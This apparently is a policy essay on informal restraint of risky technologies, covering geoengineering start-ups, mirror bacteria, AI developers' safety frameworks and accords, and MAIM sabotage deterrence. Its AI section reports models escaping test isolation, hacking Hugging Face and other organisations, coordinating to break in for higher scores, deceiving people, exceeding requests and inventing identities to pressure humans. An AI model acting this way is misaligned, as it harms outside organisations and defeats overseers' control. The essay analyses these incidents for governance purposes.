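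Informal order could also deter this, because the other four could threaten a penalty worth more than 15 units and would have good reason to carry it out. They would have time to respond, since cooling takes special aircraft and years of flights, which are hard to hide. But a government whose people are dying in heatwaves may put up with severe sanctions. And if others force it to stop suddenly after many years, the warming that the particles had masked would return within a decade or so, which could hurt everyone more than the original offence.

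### Sulphur by balloon

The first companies to try solar geoengineering, as this kind of cooling is called, have treated the same norm differently. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two weather balloons from Baja California, Mexico, without asking the authorities. The balloons carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. Iseman then co-founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits". The company claims that each gram of sulphur dioxide it puts in the stratosphere offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

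Scientists who study geoengineering were among the harshest critics of Make Sunsets, partly because they feared a backlash against their own research, but the company carried on. When Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, the company moved its launches to Nevada. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its activities in April 2025, and Florida made geoengineering a crime that summer. Other governments have had little reason to get involved, because the quantities the company releases are far too small to change the climate.

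Stardust, founded in 2023 by Israeli scientists, is a more serious venture. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in new investment, which brought its total to $75 million. It is developing its own reflective particle to use in place of sulphur, and ways to spread and monitor it. It planned to start testing particles inside a high-flying aircraft in 2026. Critics object that a company which owns the patents and keeps its data private will have a motive to play down the risks. Stardust promises to publish its findings and to deploy only if governments ask.

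Harvard scientists with far better credentials than Make Sunsets never launched a balloon. They wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, with no dust on board. Environmental groups and the council that represents the Indigenous Saami people objected, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

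Disapproval therefore stopped the team that had an advisory committee and planned to publish its data, but not the people selling credits. A norm that relies on reputation may drive out the most careful people first and leave the field to those who care least what scientists think.

### Who needs a good name?

Cline depended heavily on his reputation because a university employed him and NIH funded his research. Most biologists today would depend on theirs just as much. A 35-year-old researcher may have thirty years of grant applications ahead, and reviewers will remember a scandal. A start-up with enough money for three years doesn't have to look so far ahead, and its investors may even like a founder the establishment disapproves of.

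Private money can replace grants, but it doesn't guarantee the cooperation a company needs. Preventive needs embryologists, fertility clinics and a government that will allow the work. Stardust has little to sell unless states trust it, so scientists who advise those states can still badly damage its business. Even the richest company needs specialists, who may refuse to join or may leave, as has happened to AI developers. Make Sunsets, however, needs almost no one's help, since balloons and sulphur are easy to get.

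The important question about private actors is therefore how many other people they need. That number tends to fall as a technology matures and its equipment gets cheaper. A norm that holds firmly while only a few laboratories can do an experiment may be weak twenty years later, even if scientists believe in it just as strongly.

### The warning about mirror life

Biologists are now trying to set a norm long before anyone could break it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, writes that none exists but that one might be possible in ten to 30 years.

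In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could still feed on simple nutrients that have no left or right form, and so might spread through soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants. If this is right, a single escape would be irreversible and could exceed Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe.

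Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Giving up their own project made them more convincing than rivals who wanted it stopped would have been. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds.

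Compliance looks good so far. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against it after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar meeting. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have since said they will not pay for such work. The main British research funder did not go that far, but it added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

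Scientists also have little reason yet to make mirror bacteria. Mirror versions of single molecules are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and supports the restrictions, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". If that stays true, scientists give up very little by following the norm.

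That may not stay true, because growing mirror bacteria in a vat could one day be the cheapest way to make mirror drugs. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company insisting its mirror life was safely contained. Such a company would not need a public grant. According to an article in Think Global Health, a trained person could also fairly easily remove any built-in safeguard, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory.

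### How close is too close?

Some experts think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well. The biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, but early computer simulations suggest that few would work. As Ireland notes, the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system is less certain. Laboratories could test much of it without building anything dangerous.

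Ting Zhu, a chemist and biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, makes the most detailed case against early restrictions. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long. Since 2016 the group has also been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and it is still years from success. A bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components, many of them still undescribed. Zhu accepts that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but he thinks halting basic research now would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

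Zhu instead proposes that governments make rules once someone builds an ordinary self-reproducing cell from separate biological parts, which nobody has yet done. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so there would still be time to act. Waiting for this checkpoint is muddling through in Lindblom's sense.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject that approach. They see few reliable warning signs and argue that the first successful experiment might be the moment containment becomes impossible. They also say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that everyone has stopped.

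Zhu has a stake in the outcome, since a strict limit could end his ribosome project, but few people know better how hard the work is. The slowness of governments is a bigger problem for his proposal than the chemistry, because a checkpoint is useful only if the rules are ready when someone reaches it. By 2025, the amendment on ocean fertilisation had been pending for twelve years and was still far from taking effect.

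The norm is least settled for the mirror ribosome, which would speed up drug discovery but also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, would prefer that nobody make one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Oehm warns against drawing the line just short of disaster, because then even a small violation puts the world at risk. The villagers of Törbel could forgive a small violation because one cow too many did little damage. With mirror life, leaving a margin for error requires forbidding some work that is harmless in itself, and scientists resent such rules most.

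By late 2026 official bodies had taken up the warning without turning it into law. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urged countries to set up international guardrails well before anyone could make such an organism. Ireland found no sign of a moratorium in February, and in October the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, written for the European Commission, still treated the stopping points as a matter for discussion. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often start out thinking self-regulation may be enough, but that many change their minds after she takes them through scenarios of how things could go wrong.

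Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. In the repeated game, a victim punishes a cheat by cheating back. Making a second mirror bacterium would not target the cheat in particular, so any penalty would have to take another form, such as sanctions, and states would have to impose it before the offender succeeded.

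The proposals that rely least on goodwill restrict supplies. Governments could allow DNA manufacturers to sell mirror DNA with a few genes but not a large part of a mirror genome. This would constrain a privately funded laboratory that didn't care about its reputation, as long as it had to buy the DNA. Every country where such manufacturers operate would need this law, or customers would order from a country without it.

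## Are reputation and rivalry restraining AI developers?

Like the laboratories that would need mirror DNA, leading AI developers depend on a few suppliers, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. But AI developers are harder to restrain in other ways, because they have plenty of money and both customers and governments want what they are building. A developer known for dangerous models could lose staff, business and the goodwill of officials, but one that stops to make its models safer may lose its lead to a rival. Several companies faced both pressures at once in 2026. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release, but only after its models had hacked other organisations, and it set the terms itself.

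### The pressures on a developer

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which says what capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then require. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, which meant the framework required stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

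A company can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI's 2025 edition says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause resembles the conditional cooperation of the repeated game. But if OpenAI weakened its safeguards in response, that would do little to punish a rival that is skimping on safety to win a race, and much of the extra risk would fall on people who work for neither company.

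Staff have sometimes forced AI developers to change their plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest worked because AI specialists were scarce and Google did not want to lose them. But the promise was voluntary, and Google dropped it in 2025.

Customers and insurers restrain AI developers less than one might expect. Customers mostly pay for capable models, and the people whose systems a model hacks may not be customers. An insurer could demand good safeguards before covering a developer, as fire insurers do with factories. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to inspect those safeguards.

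Laws now back some of these pressures. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. American federal policy has relied more on voluntary cooperation. CGTN (2026) reports that President Trump scrapped President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, and that a newer order sets up a cybersecurity clearinghouse that industry can join voluntarily.

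### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reduced some safeguards on its models to test the full extent of their hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) coordinating through a message board and breaking in to improve their score on the test.

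Other developers had similar trouble. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

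By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an evaluator might object to. Mills explains that the total is high partly because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that most of the incidents had caused no known harm. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, but the task was impossible without escaping. The break-ins at real organisations are better evidence of weak control, because nobody had intended them.

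These incidents were embarrassing and widely reported, so they should have been a good test of reputation. But reputation works best when customers can switch to a competitor with a better record. A buyer on eBay can avoid a dishonest seller because there are honest ones. A bank worried about OpenAI's record can turn to Anthropic, Google or Meta, but all of them had reported incidents too. Incidents across several companies may create pressure for new rules, but they do little to make one company lose business to another.

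### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in interrupted some of its own work. It stopped its models from running code in many of its research systems until it could secure those systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models the company planned to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In late September the company said it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

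The new monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access or data theft, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. A rival that skipped the monitoring could get about 20 per cent more work from its models on the same chips, which is a real temptation when chips are scarce.

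The clearest case of restraint came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No law required OpenAI to withhold the model, which it had already praised as state of the art. A company that cared only about being first would probably have released it or kept quiet about the test results.

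OpenAI's reasons are harder to identify. Some of its leaders may have thought the release was wrong. A deceptive model is also a poor product, so commercial caution could have been enough. OpenAI was also under political pressure. TechSpot notes that it announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. If companies hold back because they expect Congress to act if they don't, their restraint depends partly on formal government and may weaken when the threat passes.

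The sacrifice also turned out to be fairly small. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it roughly tied Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay while competitors moved ahead.

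Not all investors push for speed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu also cites a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The dismissed warnings are the more worrying evidence, because the people best placed to prevent the incidents had apparently spoken up in time.

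### How much can outsiders see?

Outside evaluators are supposed to make a company's promises more credible. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

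Anthropic had shown METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review therefore worked as an outside check should, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing it. But METR cannot stop a release or impose a fine. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance also weakens as models become more capable.

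Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

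Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company has good reasons to protect details of its models, especially models that can hack, and staff who ignore security rules could do damage. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they can't tell exactly what they're allowed to share. That lowers q, the chance in the repeated game that somebody will report a serious problem.

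Five weeks later OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would work as embedded assessors on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Embedded assessment could be a large improvement on reading a company's own report. Its value depends largely on whether assessors can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether OpenAI keeps inviting them afterwards.

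### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive all the reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

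The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
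| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring its minimum standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Journalists can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also covers only six companies. It doesn't include any Chinese developer, or Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House pledges of 2023.

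Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are plausible. The financial standards of the G7's money-laundering task force also began as a voluntary project, and according to the accord, it may make sense to turn its measures into law later.

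### Marks for earlier promises

The 2023 pledges are a useful precedent because researchers have had time to check them. The first seven companies to sign promised, among other things, to test models before release and to let outsiders look for flaws. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies that had signed by then were keeping them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On securing model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

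A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. The result still matters for informal order, because other people can't reward or punish conduct they can't see. The ranking also proved a poor guide to what came next, since the highest-scoring company's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

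Researchers have also graded the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. Twenty companies eventually made that promise, and 12 had published a framework by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and colleagues scored these 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any framework said how much risk was acceptable or what capability would make the company stop development.

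The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their wider conduct. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the lowest, a D−, to Alibaba. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, but the other studies also found large differences between companies. Reputation may help explain the better marks, since Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as careful, but it has evidently not brought the weaker companies up to the same level.

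Developers can also face few consequences for breaking a promise. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but published the first safety details only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google denied this, and no body could settle the dispute.

### Private regulators that compete

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposes a way to give private oversight more force without creating a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he describes the problems of understanding and controlling AI systems as classic "muddle through" problems, which people will solve bit by bit and never perfectly. His aim is "a modicum of order" rather than complete control. The scheme works like this:

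1. A legislature lets a public body license private organisations to set and check safety standards.
2. An AI developer may choose to join one of them, which audits it regularly and certifies it if it meets the standards.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless or deceitful.
4. The private organisation can withdraw the certificate of a developer that breaks the rules.
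5. The public body can withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignores such violations.

Ball has several arguments against a single government regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their income. Regulators of AI will probably need AI to do their work, but governments are slow to adopt new technology. Even popular agencies can be underfunded. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American controls on chip exports with old computer systems. Developers are also wary of sharing safety information directly with one another, because that could break competition law. They may trust a neutral private body more than an official one.

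Developers may pick the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. That threat will work only if the public body can recognise a bad audit, which requires much of the expertise Ball thinks governments lack.

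The reward also fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. Ball's proposal would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse by customers, but no customer asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A developer would remain liable for such harm whether or not it joined. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against vast harm anyway, since a company can't pay more than it is worth. A developer that expects few lawsuits, perhaps because it is abroad, also has little reason to join.

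Still, Ball's scheme would replace a promise that nobody checks with one that has consequences if broken. California's legislature passed a related bill in 2026, SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. In September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced the company's support for it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He added that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now backed until the recent jump in AI capabilities made it reconsider.

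### Sabotage as a deterrent

Ball's scheme would restrain companies within one country. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that states could restrain each other, because no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

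The sabotage could begin with spies covertly tampering with a training run or degrading the chips. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these stages of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and agree on ways to inspect AI projects, so that nobody attacks by mistake.

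Unlike most punishments that informal order relies on, sabotage under MAIM comes before the damage is done. Even certain punishment cannot deter a state if the prize is large enough, but sabotage would remove the prize. That makes MAIM the most serious attempt to extend informal deterrence to a technology that could put its owner beyond punishment.

How much rivalry restrains AI developers depends heavily on whether rivals can detect a decisive project in time. Suppose spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering such a project. If it takes a year, they have a 72 per cent chance of discovering it before it finishes, but if AI researchers speed it up to three months, the chance falls to 27 per cent. If half of all sabotage attempts succeed, the chances of stopping the project are 36 per cent and 14 per cent respectively. Satellites can easily spot large data centres but can't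 show what they are training, and a decisive advance might come from a better method rather than a larger data centre.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also question whether states could tell how close a rival was, and whether attacks would do more than delay it. They warn that plans for preventive attacks could make a crisis more dangerous. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines. He would set them well before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, since a line can't deter a rival if states recognise it only after the rival has crossed it.

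In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to such critics by arguing, in part, that deterrence has never required perfect certainty. This is true of nuclear deterrence, where even a small chance of losing a city is frightening. But a government whose bid for superintelligence fails may lose only money and some damaged equipment, so it might try again if it has enough of both.

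MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction, under which both sides in the Cold War accepted that the other had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate if they were used. A state acting on MAIM would attack to stop a rival from getting a technology at all, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Iran in 2025. Those precedents are awkward for MAIM because the bombing destroyed important facilities but left inspectors or spies less able to see what remained. China or the United States could hide its work too, and either could hit back much harder than Iraq.

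Leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence was near and would be decisive. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through society, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, would see no reason to bomb a data centre. If one government believes in the danger and its rival does not, the first may attack over something the second regards as ordinary business.

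### Calls for a binding agreement

Some AI company leaders no longer think voluntary restraint is enough. Lehane wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress for mandatory rules covering the handful of companies at the frontier. Such rules would remove much of a company's fear that restraint will only help its rivals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared standards and said there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

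Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, is sceptical of such statements. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), he writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose particular proposals. OpenAI's support for specific Californian bills is some evidence against this. More broadly, Chesterman argues that international rules on AI are fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, and that a few companies make the most important choices. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven major international initiatives on AI. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, and about a hundred to none.

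On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. If the compact contains only principles, it will be closer to the Seoul pledges than to an arms control treaty. Even so, a duty to disclose incidents would help, because other governments would no longer have to rely on companies to volunteer the information or journalists to uncover it.

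MIRI has drafted a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, well below what the largest models already need, and monitor runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The proposal relies on advanced chips being physical objects that few factories can make, the same kind of bottleneck that made nuclear weapons easier to control.

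A limit on calculations would not work for long by itself. Ball cites improvements of about 400 per cent a year in the efficiency of AI methods. At that rate, developers could in two years do with 10²⁴ calculations what now takes 25 times as many. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Compliance with that ban would be much harder to check, since a new method can fit on a laptop. The ban would need AI researchers to show something like the professional restraint that biologists have shown over mirror life, even though AI researchers have far more to gain by continuing.

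Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chesterman agrees with Patrick that major new institutions need a crisis first, and at a UN summit in 2024 he saw no willingness to do anything ambitious on AI and little or no money for it. The hacking incidents of 2026 frightened governments and companies, but the United States responded with a voluntary accord.

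A treaty would rely on deterrence too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for an international ban and say that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks it. MAIM has the same final penalty, but under a treaty, states would have agreed beforehand on what was prohibited, and inspectors could have examined the data centre before anyone bombed it.

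## Can societies learn by trial and error when an error could be a disaster?

MIRI wants to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, because it doubts that humanity would survive a first serious mistake with it. With most other technologies, people have learned by making mistakes and correcting them. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse, the students of Lindblom who studied recombinant DNA, asked how far people can rely on that method. Americans had lived for decades with nuclear reactors and tens of thousands of industrial chemicals without a catastrophe, and they wanted to know whether this was luck. They began by assuming that the government had handled these risks badly.

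### Why trial and error ought to fail

They saw several reasons to expect the worst. Some trials expose the whole planet at once, so one mistake can harm billions of people. Some damage is lasting or permanent. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover, and an extinct species never returns. Feedback is often slow. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to build up, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There are also too many hazards to watch. American industry used more than 60,000 chemicals.

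Trial and error worked surprisingly well for pesticides. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers started spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists tested this by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the blossom had gone. In 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples. British newspapers ran nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials, the government threatened an embargo, and American exporters began to limit the residues. This is mutual adjustment much as Lindblom described it. It worked because people could see the harm, and it was small enough for everyone to carry on and try something else.

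Morone and Woodhouse think ordinary trial and error works only when errors are bearable and feedback is fairly prompt and clear. When either condition is missing, they advise changing the conditions rather than giving up on learning. If an error would be too severe, regulators should limit the possible damage before experimenting. If feedback would come too late, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work.

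### How American regulators managed

Regulators were using five strategies, though rarely all of them together:

1. Protect against the worst by containing the hazard, restricting the technology, or designing it so that mistakes don't turn into accidents.
2. Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain, for instance by making the promoter of a product prove that it is safe.
3. Test the risk under controlled conditions instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.
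4. Set priorities, because nobody can study every hazard.
5. Learn from experience, and tighten or relax the precautions accordingly.

Recombinant DNA research came closest to the full set. Morone and Woodhouse judged that the United States had a "reasonably reliable system" for finding and analysing potential catastrophes. They attributed the good record partly to luck, harm that had not yet shown up and improvised fixes, but they also gave sensible regulation a fair share of the credit.

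They were less impressed by how regulators set priorities. They quoted estimates that highway safety programmes cost $140,000 per life saved and a device to control hydrogen in reactors cost $3 billion per life saved. On those figures, the same money would save about 21,000 times as many lives on the roads. They wanted regulators to deal with the worst neglected dangers before refining protection against familiar ones.

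This is good evidence for Lindblom's step-by-step method, but much weaker evidence for informal order. Beekeepers, journalists and curious scientists supplied many of the warnings, but those who acted on them usually had legal powers. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse to license a reactor, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could ban a chemical. When the EPA fell behind in responding to recommendations that it test certain chemicals, an environmental group sued and a court ordered the agency to produce a plan, whereas rival states have no court that can give them such orders.

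Morone and Woodhouse also left out military technology, where they thought the potential for catastrophe was almost certainly greater. They left out other countries too. In December 1984 gas leaked from a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed at least 2,000 people. The plant had apparently turned off the tank's cooling unit to save money. The equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and a supervisor put off dealing with the leak until after a tea break. The same industry had a far better record in the United States, so the technology alone can't explain American safety.

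They studied threats that might kill thousands of people a year. That is far below Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, so even a perfect American record would be weak evidence of whether the five strategies can cope with one.

### Reactors that forgive mistakes

The first regulators of nuclear power assumed that people would make errors and tried to keep those errors from hurting the public. In the late 1940s a committee of scientists led by the physicist Edward Teller insisted on keeping reactors away from cities. It made the government move one planned test reactor from the outskirts of Chicago to the Idaho desert. When General Electric scientists wanted to build a reactor near Schenectady, New York, they offered to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere, and such containment became standard.

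Submarines needed another approach, because a crew can't live far from its own reactor. Engineers gave submarine reactors wide safety margins and backups for every important part. By the late 1950s commercial reactors had to have both kinds of protection.

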